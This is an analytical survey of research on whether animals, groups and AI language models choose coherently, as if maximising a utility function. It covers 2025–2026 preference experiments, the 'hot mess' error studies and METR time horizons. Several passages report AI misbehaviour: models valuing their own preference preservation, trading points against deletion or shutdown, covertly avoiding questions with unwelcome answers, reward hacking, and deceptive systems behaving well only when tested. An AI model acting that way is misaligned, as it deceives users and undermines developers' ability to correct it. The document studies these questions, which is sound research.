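Grey jays survive the northern winter by hiding thousands of pieces of food and finding them again. In a 2001 experiment, the biologist Thomas Waite let jays choose between raisins inside tubes. One raisin was 28 centimetres in, two were 42 centimetres in and three were 56 centimetres in. The birds preferred one raisin to two, and two to three, but they didn't prefer one to three. These preferences break transitivity and suggest that the birds were comparing each pair of options directly instead of giving each option a separate value.

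In 2007 Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed with a mathematical model that an animal can maximise its chance of survival by choosing intransitively, if its current options will probably be available again later. A small, safe meal may be the better choice now if a large, risky one will still be available tomorrow, but not if the alternative is something else. Here too, one could restore transitivity by including the options available tomorrow in the description of each current option.

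Ant colonies can choose more consistently than single ants. In 2009 Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt let colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choose between two nest sites, each better than the other in one respect, and then added a third, less attractive site. Individual animals often change their preference between two options when a poor third one is added, but the colonies didn't. Takao Sasaki and Pratt later found that single ants from such colonies did change their preferences, while whole colonies did not.

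Edwards and Pratt's explanation is that most of the ants visit only one site, so hardly any compare sites. An ant that finds a good site brings others there faster, and the colony moves when enough ants have gathered. The company board discussed earlier is the opposite case, because its votes were circular even though its directors' own preferences weren't. A group's consistency depends heavily on how it combines its members' choices, so we can't infer it from the members' ability. The same should apply to a group of AI agents working together.

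### Dividing money equally

A rule that ignores most of the available information can match a method designed to find the best choice. In a 2009 paper, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 models for choosing investments with the simple rule of dividing the money equally. The models estimate each asset's average return, how much its returns vary and how the assets move together, and most use these estimates to calculate a mix with the best balance of return and risk. Across seven sets of market data, none of the 14 did consistently better than equal division on investments made after the estimation period.

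The models lost their advantage through estimation error. Suppose two funds each earn, on average, 0.5% a month more than a savings account, and their monthly returns vary independently with a standard deviation of 5%. The best mix is half and half. An investor who doesn't know this estimates each fund's return by averaging the last 120 months. The typical error in such an average is 5% ÷ √120, or about 0.46 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the 0.5% the investor is trying to estimate.

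If the estimate for the first fund is too high by this amount and the estimate for the second is too low by the same amount, the investor thinks the funds earn 0.96% and 0.04%. When the funds are independent and equally variable, the optimal shares are proportional to these estimates, so under the model 96% of the money goes into the first fund. The true average return is still 0.5%, but the portfolio's standard deviation is about 4.8% instead of 3.5%, so the investor takes on about a third more risk for no extra return.

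Getting the shares exactly right also gains little. If the funds earned 0.55% and 0.45%, the best mix would be 55% and 45%, which would improve the return per unit of risk by about half of one per cent compared with equal division. With 25 assets, the model requires estimates of 350 averages, variances and relationships between pairs of assets, and each error moves the mix away from the best one. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

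Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that the models did badly because they relied too heavily on recent average returns, and that optimisation does better than equal division when it starts from longer records or just from plausible assumptions. Expected utility theory doesn't require treating a poor estimate as the truth. An ideal reasoner would account for the uncertainty in the estimates, and would often end up close to equal shares. Some of the 14 models were designed to account for this uncertainty and still didn't consistently beat equal division.

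The evidence on estimation error applies to machines better than almost anything else in this section, because the error comes from arithmetic, not human psychology. A more intelligent investor might learn something from company accounts or the news, but can't lengthen the record of past returns. Any system that picks the plan with the highest estimated value from a long list has the same problem, because it will often pick a plan it has overestimated. A capable system in an uncertain world may therefore do well to use simple rules, and its behaviour may then be hard to predict from a utility function. A system that doesn't allow for its errors may pursue a bad plan with great confidence.

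### Ranking humans, animals, models and organisations

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked whether smarter things are more coherent. He noted that stories about a misaligned superintelligence assume it will single-mindedly pursue one goal, whereas people, who seem to be the smartest creatures, are a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. He suspected that greater intelligence generally makes behaviour less coherent, because complex systems are harder to constrain.

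To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most with experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them supplied lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations, 60 in all. Five people ranked everything on the lists by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked it by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. He described coherence in several ways, including how well one could explain something's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function".

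Within each group (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the raters ranked the more intelligent members lower for coherence. They also judged the AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence, but these were models from early 2023, so that comparison is weak evidence about current systems.

The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence, but they disagreed widely about coherence and may not all have been answering the same question. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that behaviour can look incoherent because people don't understand it. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but look less so because people can explain less of what they do. This is a serious problem for the result, since smarter creatures generally do a wider range of things for less obvious reasons. A sea anemone that closes when something touches it is easy to describe as pursuing one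 goal, mostly because it can do little else. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive.

Many critics accepted Sohl-Dickstein's rankings but objected to his conclusion that superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal is unlikely. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* read his argument as depending on the premise that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, and found that premise obviously wrong. Sohl-Dickstein thought incoherent AI could still do harm, and expected its failures to resemble industrial accidents. But his reassurance about catastrophe does depend on something like that premise.

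The premise fails for people. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case (and the blog post is worse)* criticises a later paper that cites the survey alongside experiments on model errors. A commenter on the critique accepts that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human in the survey's sense, but orcas trying to build a civilisation would be much safer living next to the worm than next to humans. The same commenter thinks that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more powerful. In *Notes on "the hot mess theory of AI misalignment"*, Jakub proposes asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is.

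Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this objection. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share that it applies coherently. Suppose one agent has a capability of 10 and applies 90% of it coherently, and another has a capability of 100 and applies only 30% of it coherently. The second is less coherent, but its effective capability is 30, compared with 9 for the first. The survey couldn't show which of the two factors changes faster, because it collected only rankings.

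The objection is convincing about power to do harm, but the survey is still some evidence against predictions that depend on a single fixed goal. People have transformed the planet without agreeing on what they want or sticking to it for long, so an agent can be very capable without being coherent in the survey's sense. Capable machines may be different, because evolution produced the living creatures in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, while developers train AI systems for chosen purposes and can change the training if a system keeps undermining its own work. Sohl-Dickstein also allows that sufficiently intelligent agents might examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent, as people may do when they set up an organisation with a mission.

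The human experiments are similarly limited. They compare people with other people, and we can't infer from a weak correlation within that narrow range what would happen far beyond it. The subjects who endorsed an axiom in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment also had to apply it in their heads, and they broke it as often as everyone else. A software agent could instead pass its gambles to a short program that calculates their expected utility, an option that people mostly lack. Given fixed utilities, the program would never make Allais's choices. But few real decisions come as a list of prizes and probabilities, so the agent would still have to estimate the numbers, and it would face the same estimation errors as the investors.

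## Choice experiments on language models

Few people would answer more than a few hundred questions about their preferences, but researchers can ask a language model hundreds of thousands and repeat any of them with the options swapped. Since 2025, several groups have tested models' choices this way. Some report that a utility function predicts nearly all of a model's choices, while others find little coherence. The groups also disagree about whether more capable models are more coherent.

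### Fitting a utility to each outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and told each model to answer only "A" or "B" for the one it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times in each order, because a model's answer can vary between tries. For each pair, they calculated how often the model chose one option over the other, such as the kayak over a horse 92% of the time.

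They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these frequencies. In the kind of model they used, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, an outcome's utility varies from moment to moment along a bell curve with average μ and spread σ. The chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the kayak has an average of 1 and the horse an average of 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the number in the outer brackets is about 1.41 and the predicted frequency is 92%. A computer adjusts all the averages and spreads until the predictions match the observed frequencies as closely as possible.

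The main test is whether the fitted utilities predict choices that were left out of the fit. If the researchers left out the comparison between the kayak and the horse, they could still estimate a utility for each from its comparisons with other outcomes. The prediction would be correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher utility. Accuracy on these held-out pairs rose steadily with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Cycles, the pattern that money pumps exploit, became rarer. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples.

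Held-out accuracy can make a model's preferences look more finely ranked than they are. Suppose half the outcomes are good and half are bad, and a model always picks good over bad but otherwise chooses at random. A utility function with only two values would predict about 75% of its choices. But the model would produce cycles in about 6% of triples, so a cycle rate below 1% suggests a finer ranking.

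The fitted utilities come from how often a model chooses something, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's come from choices between gambles, so the two may not agree. To check, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries as well. If getting $100 has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of 0.5. The gaps between fitted and expected utilities were smaller in more capable models, even when a model had to estimate the probabilities, as with the winner of a future election. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to testing expected utility itself.

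Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity with a simple formula, which was more accurate for larger models. The models therefore contain information about the utilities, but an explicit maximiser would also search for actions with high utility. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

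Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve, a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N people in each country. They then used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American ones, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show a model resisting changes to its values.

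They conclude that meaningful value systems have emerged in language models and become more coherent with scale. The newest models they tested date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems, but later researchers have tested the general claim.

### Position and other irrelevant features

Models often favour an option because of where it appears, which is called position bias. It is easy to see in a forced choice between "A" and "B", because a biased model gives the same letter when the options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in such cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Their evidence is that the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better if answers from both orders are averaged, which turns "always A" into 50–50. Their interpretation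 seems reasonable for near-ties, since someone who doesn't care which of two things they get loses nothing by always taking the first.

Some position bias is far too strong for that explanation. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. They measured position bias on the chess rating scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. When choosing between professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points towards the first, so if the two were equally attractive, the odds of it picking the first would be about 257 to 1. If it preferred the second task by 600 points, enough to choose it 97% of the time without the bias, it would still pick the first about 89% of the time.

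The best models in the experiment were much less biased. GPT 5.4 chose the second of two equally attractive professional tasks about 61% of the time. Models that reasoned before answering had an average bias of about 100 points on these tasks, compared with 417 for the others, perhaps because reasoning lets them consider both options.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested the effect of irrelevant features in a narrower setting. Twelve models chose between investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. One option might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with one of 20%. The model had to answer with a single letter. For models whose internals are open to inspection, the researchers could read the score the model gave each letter before it picked one, so they didn't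 have to estimate its preferences from repeated answers.

The models responded sensibly to the content of the options. They almost never took an investment with a lower return and more risk, their choices changed smoothly as returns and risks changed, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to another position could change how highly a model valued it. So could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. Economists call this second effect a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom for lotteries. Individual ants make the same mistake when they choose nest sites.

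Suppose a model favours investment A over B by 4 to 1, and adding a bad investment C changes the odds to 3 to 2. The model still prefers A, but when it picks one of the two, it now picks B 40% of the time instead of 20%. If the odds had started almost even, a shift of the same size would have reversed the preference. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable but their strength was not. Anyone who controls which options a model sees could therefore influence its close decisions, though each of these decisions matters little by the model's own standards.

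All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices matched the target closely. So developers can train a system to choose as if it had a particular utility function, at least for simple choices between investments.

### Small improvements

A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that it lacks a settled preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but an agent that is exactly indifferent also satisfies completeness. To tell indifference from a preferential gap, an experimenter has to improve one of the options slightly, as Thornley did by adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg.

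Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used small improvements to test consistency more generally. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder that might run from a very deep recession to a very mild one. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and GPT-5.5. They then had each model choose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with half the trials in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the seven versions of an outcome over one statement.

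A coherent model should never choose an option less often because it has got better. Suppose the seven versions, from worst to best, win this many of their 20 trials:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Failing curve | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The first curve never falls, so it passes. The second fails because version 5 wins one fewer time than version 4. A model's strict monotonicity is the percentage of its curves that pass. It averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations.

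The test is strict because a single fall fails a curve. A pass rate of 59.5% is what one would expect if each of the six steps in a curve had only about an 8% chance of being a fall. A gentler measure is the share of a curve's variation that the closest curve without a fall accounts for. For the failing curve, the closest such curve has 9.5 wins at both version 4 and version 5, and it accounts for 99.7% of the variation. The models averaged 93% on this measure. When the researchers asked models to choose between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97% of the time.

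Chance could produce some of the falls. If a model's true probabilities of choosing each version followed the passing curve exactly, and its 20 answers were independent, more than half of its observed curves would still fall somewhere. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting to zero the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They also acknowledge that a model may be unable to tell some neighbouring versions apart.

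The test is also too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always answered "A" would win 10 of 20 trials with every version and score 100%. Ajayi and colleagues also report the share of curves with a statistically clear trend, which shows how often choices follow the ladder. The table gives both measures for the models they tested with and without reasoning.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without → with reasoning | Curves with a clear trend, without → with reasoning |
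|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity a lot in the three GPT-5.4 models and slightly in two others, but lowered it in GLM-4.5. It also made clear trends less common in all six, so some of the increase in strict monotonicity may come from models giving the same answer however good the option gets. This applies particularly to Opus 4.6, which has the highest strict monotonicity of any configuration but a nearly flat average curve.

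Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

A model can produce a fall in the curve without working against its own preferences. Suppose it picks version 4 over a statement, the statement over version 5, and version 5 over version 4. No utility function fits these choices, but an agent with a gap between the statement and both versions could make them by picking arbitrarily. The lowest scores were for religion and personal freedom, where people's values often conflict. This is weak evidence for gaps, since only four of the 100 ladders concerned those subjects.

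*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) also varied outcomes by degrees, but used outcomes that might matter to an AI system. A model had to pick 1, 2 or 3, received that many points, and was told to get as many as possible. In five versions of the game, picking 3 would also lead to something bad for the model, such as deletion, shutdown or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, picking 2 earned it free time. Eight models played all six versions, 50 times at each level.

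They found meaningful coherence in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and category. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually gave up the three points as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. The other four had a sharp threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, stopped taking the three points when the severity of deletion rose from 4 to 5. Another 17 combinations showed a weak trade-off, and the remaining 26 showed none.

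These figures understate how consistent the models were. Choices counted as coherent only if they changed in one direction, so a single small reversal could disqualify a strong response. Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the three points to never taking them as capability restrictions increased, but the result counted as weak because the change wasn't steady. An agent that cared only about points, as the instructions told it to, would always take the three points, so its choices would fit a utility function perfectly and still count as showing no trade-off. Three older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, accounted for 17 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off. The experiment shows that models rarely weigh these threats and rewards against points in an orderly way, which is a narrower claim than that their preferences are incoherent.

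### Doing the chosen task

In most of these experiments, nothing happened to a model as a result of its answer. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show in choices whose consequences they face. The two often differ in people. This is why Wang and colleagues made their models carry out the tasks they chose. A model wrote its choice on the first line and then had to answer the question or start the work. (With the professional tasks, the researchers stopped it after about a paragraph or two, but the model didn't know that they would.)

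In the largest of their comparisons, the models chose between two questions at a time from a set of 200, mostly real ones from Quora. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Part of this came from position bias. Each pair appeared in a random order, so a model that always took the first option would in effect choose questions at random and produce many cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and a measure based only on the models' ranks was no longer statistically significant. With professional tasks, the correlation fell to −0.25 once they left out the most biased models, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

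Wang and colleagues argue that the biased models belong in the analysis because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is right for measuring how consistently a model behaves, but it is less helpful for judging whether capable models have better-ordered values, since a model might become more consistent just by getting better at reading both options before it answers.

The models had some preferences that nobody seems to have trained on purpose. They were more likely to choose the shorter of two lists when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that can choose its questions can avoid telling people unpleasant truths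 without flattering them. Doing a task is a real consequence of choosing it, but it isn't clear whether a model loses anything it cares about by doing a longer one.

If a model's preferences work like a person's goals, it should also try harder for an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did, separately for religions, animal species, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and the worst fit predicted 88.9%.

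They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of an imaginary competition, and the prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

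The entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, and the margin of error (48.7% to 53.6%) includes an even split. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have done better, because urging them to make a strong effort raised their win rate to 76.8%, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" raised its win rate to 61.2%.

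Suppose that extra effort raises a maximiser's chance of winning by 10 percentage points but lowers its utility by 0.5. The maximiser would try harder for an outcome worth 8, because the effort would add 0.8 to its expected utility, but not for an outcome worth 2, because the effort would add only 0.2. If effort didn't lower its utility, the maximiser would do its best for either outcome, but then urging it to try harder would have had no effect.

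The experiment doesn't completely rule out a maximiser. A model may not have believed in the sponsor, or it may have disliked effort more than it valued either outcome. In three of the four groups, both outcomes saved lives, so less may have been at stake than the rankings suggest. What the sponsor would fund did have some effect on the models' entries. When the sponsor would fund something generally harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. But training against helping with harmful projects could explain that result without any general motive to bring about preferred outcomes.

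The simplest explanation is that a model's stated ranking has little influence on how well it writes, though it may influence other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. GPT-4o's apparent preference for Japanese lives might therefore affect its advice about where to send aid, even if it doesn't improve the model's performance on tasks that would benefit Japan.

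### Why the studies disagree about capability

The studies of capability disagree partly because they measure different things:

| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Cycles in stated choices | Rarer in more capable models |
| Wang and colleagues | Cycles in choices of tasks to perform | Rarer in more capable models for questions, but unclear for professional tasks |
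| Ajayi and colleagues | Whether improving an option ever makes a model choose it less | No reliable gain with size |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Whether a preferred outcome improves a model's work | No reliable effect in any of seven models |

A model can do well on cycles and badly on monotonicity. Most triples drawn from 500 varied outcomes include at least one large difference, such as between receiving $500,000 and an asteroid striking the Earth. A model that ranks very different outcomes correctly will produce few cycles. The ladders consist of small differences, where position and wording can easily change the answer, and a curve is monotonic only if it does not fall at any of six steps.

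The two studies also tested different ranges of models. Mazeika and colleagues included one with only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which may struggle to follow the question. Coherence is bound to improve at first as models learn to read the options. Nearly all the models Ajayi and colleagues tested could already do this, since even the worst picked the better of two versions 91% of the time, so there was less room for improvement. They also compared models mainly by size, which is now a poor guide to capability because developers train small models on the output of large ones. Because they tested only a few model families, they can't show that capability makes no difference to monotonicity.

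Whether a model's preferences motivate its behavior is a separate question, and the most important one for the off-switch argument. A model might consistently rank staying on above being switched off when asked, but it will disable the switch only if that ranking affects what it does while working on something else. Zhou and Ackerman found no effect of models' preferences on the quality of their writing, while simply telling the models to try harder had a large effect. But the models wrote one short piece at a time and could not act on their preferences in any other way.

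## Experiments on consistency and goal pursuit in long tasks

An agent that disables its off switch to finish a job has to work towards the same outcome over many steps. Testing whether a language model does this requires longer tasks than choosing between two short descriptions or writing a single essay. Researchers have used longer tasks to measure how consistent models' errors are, how much work models can complete, and how fully they use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given.

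### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. Their measure was error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts. They wrote the error as the sum of two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the sum of the squared bias and the variance. For example, a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06 give an error-incoherence of 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6.

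This ratio does not depend on the size of the error. A nearly perfect system with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 has about a hundredth of the error in the first example, but its error-incoherence is 0.999.

Error-incoherence has a simple meaning for the study's programming tasks, where small tests check whether a model's code works. Suppose a model passes a particular test 70% of the time. The total error is 0.30, the squared bias is 0.30² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7, the same as the pass rate. Over many tests, if we pick one of the model's failures at random, the error-incoherence is the chance that a fresh attempt at the same test would pass. This is useful to know, but it falls far short of showing whether the model has a stable goal.

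Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and a questionnaire on topics such as self-preservation. The models attempted each question at least 30 times.

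### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The most robust finding, from Hägele and colleagues, is that error-incoherence was higher for questions the models reasoned about for longer and for software repairs that took more actions.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To reduce this problem, the researchers also split attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

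One critic wasn't persuaded, because a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the four answers, while a long one can make a case for any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. A model may also reason for longer when it is uncertain which answer is right, and another of the paper's results fits this explanation. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors less consistent, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence.

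Difficulty alone could have raised or lowered error-incoherence, because bias in this measure includes every consistent failure, even one that comes from lack of ability. A model that never passes a very hard test, for example, has an error-incoherence of 0 on it. The main trend is therefore a real observation about these models, though its cause remains unclear. A commenter had called the trend trivial, arguing that people and machines make more mistakes on harder tasks and that there is no reason to expect consistent pursuit of a wrong goal to become more common as well.

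Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues used 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers they averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the first example above, averaging six answers would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.2. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

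### Model size

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. This happened because bias shrank at a similar rate at every difficulty, while variance shrank more slowly on the hard questions. Meta's Llama 3, one of the other open models tested, showed no such rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

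The clearest rise with size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

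*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the smaller networks had a large bias because they got stuck, rather than because they were aiming at some other point. This objection is fair and makes the experiment weak evidence about whether larger systems will pursue wrong goals. The critique also argues that the original paper's abstract is selective in its emphasis. The abstract highlights the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, but error-incoherence stayed the same or fell in most comparisons by size. For example, in Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

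One of the paper's authors replied that the balance of evidence depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He counted two clear cases of incoherence rising with intelligence, against one mixed case. The two were the artificial task and Sohl-Dickstein's survey, in which people ranked smarter creatures and organisations as less coherent. The survey concerns a different property, though. The revised blog post that accompanies the paper calls the relationship between incoherence and intelligence "inconsistent", which is fair. An inconsistent relationship is still evidence against the view that larger models will become steadily more consistent in their errors.

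### What the measure leaves out

The critique's main objection is to the word "incoherence", which the original paper and blog post used without qualification. Readers could easily take the results to mean that advanced AI would be too muddled to pursue a goal. This doesn't follow, because the nearly perfect system above would be extremely reliable, and might be very dangerous if someone gave it a harmful task.

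In reply, one author agreed that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. He suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. He also listed related properties the study hadn't measured, including how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", and the blog post refers to incoherence in errors.

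Consistency within a single attempt is particularly important for risk. A model might acquire a different unwanted goal in each run and pursue it competently to the end. Its errors would look scattered across runs, but any one run could do a lot of harm.

A commenter defended the paper on this point by arguing that a system that plans well but has the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it knows which action serves that goal best. A system that picked a new goal for every run would have to keep track of its choice, or it would achieve little. Errors that vary between runs are therefore some evidence against the combination of excellent planning and a fixed wrong goal. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak when the errors are wrong answers to science questions, which probably have little to do with any goal beyond answering correctly.

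The critique also complains that the paper assumes away systems that deceive their developers. A co-author of the paper replied that such a system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct by definition, but researchers can calculate bias only from behaviour they observe. A system that behaved well whenever they tested it would give them almost no errors to analyse.

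Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Among all systems that change over time, those that optimise one fixed goal are extremely rare, so developers shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. Critics pointed out that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare in this sense, yet training has produced plenty. The team replied that this is their point, because every useful property takes work. The argument therefore supports the modest claim that nothing makes a language model a maximiser by default, but it can't show how far training will push one in that direction.

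The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In the blog post's example, an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Hägele and colleagues make an exception for goals that developers train by mistake. If training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will do the wrong thing more consistently. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. They believe their own tasks had no serious fault of this kind, so the experiments don't test the case that worries them most.

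### Time horizons

While researchers argued about the form of models' errors, the tasks that models could complete got much longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people, and the model may need far less time.

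In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its estimates with more tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The highest value on METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as new models appear, was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, estimated that horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

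A newer model can easily have both a longer time horizon and less consistent errors than an older one. Suppose the older model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20 on a set of long tasks, and the newer one has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08. The total error has fallen from 0.50 to 0.10, so the newer model completes far more of the work, but its error-incoherence has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 because bias fell by a larger proportion than variance. Hägele and colleagues describe how errors vary when they occur, whereas METR measures how often a model succeeds.

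A given model may get less consistent as tasks get longer, even though each new model can handle longer tasks than the one before. For someone worried about an AI system taking control of computers, the growth in what models can complete matters more than the pattern of the remaining errors, particularly if the system can detect a failed step and try again.

The exact horizons are quite uncertain. METR averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats the average as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) let these times vary in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A model with a measured horizon of 10 hours might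 really have one of about 4 hours, or 23. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

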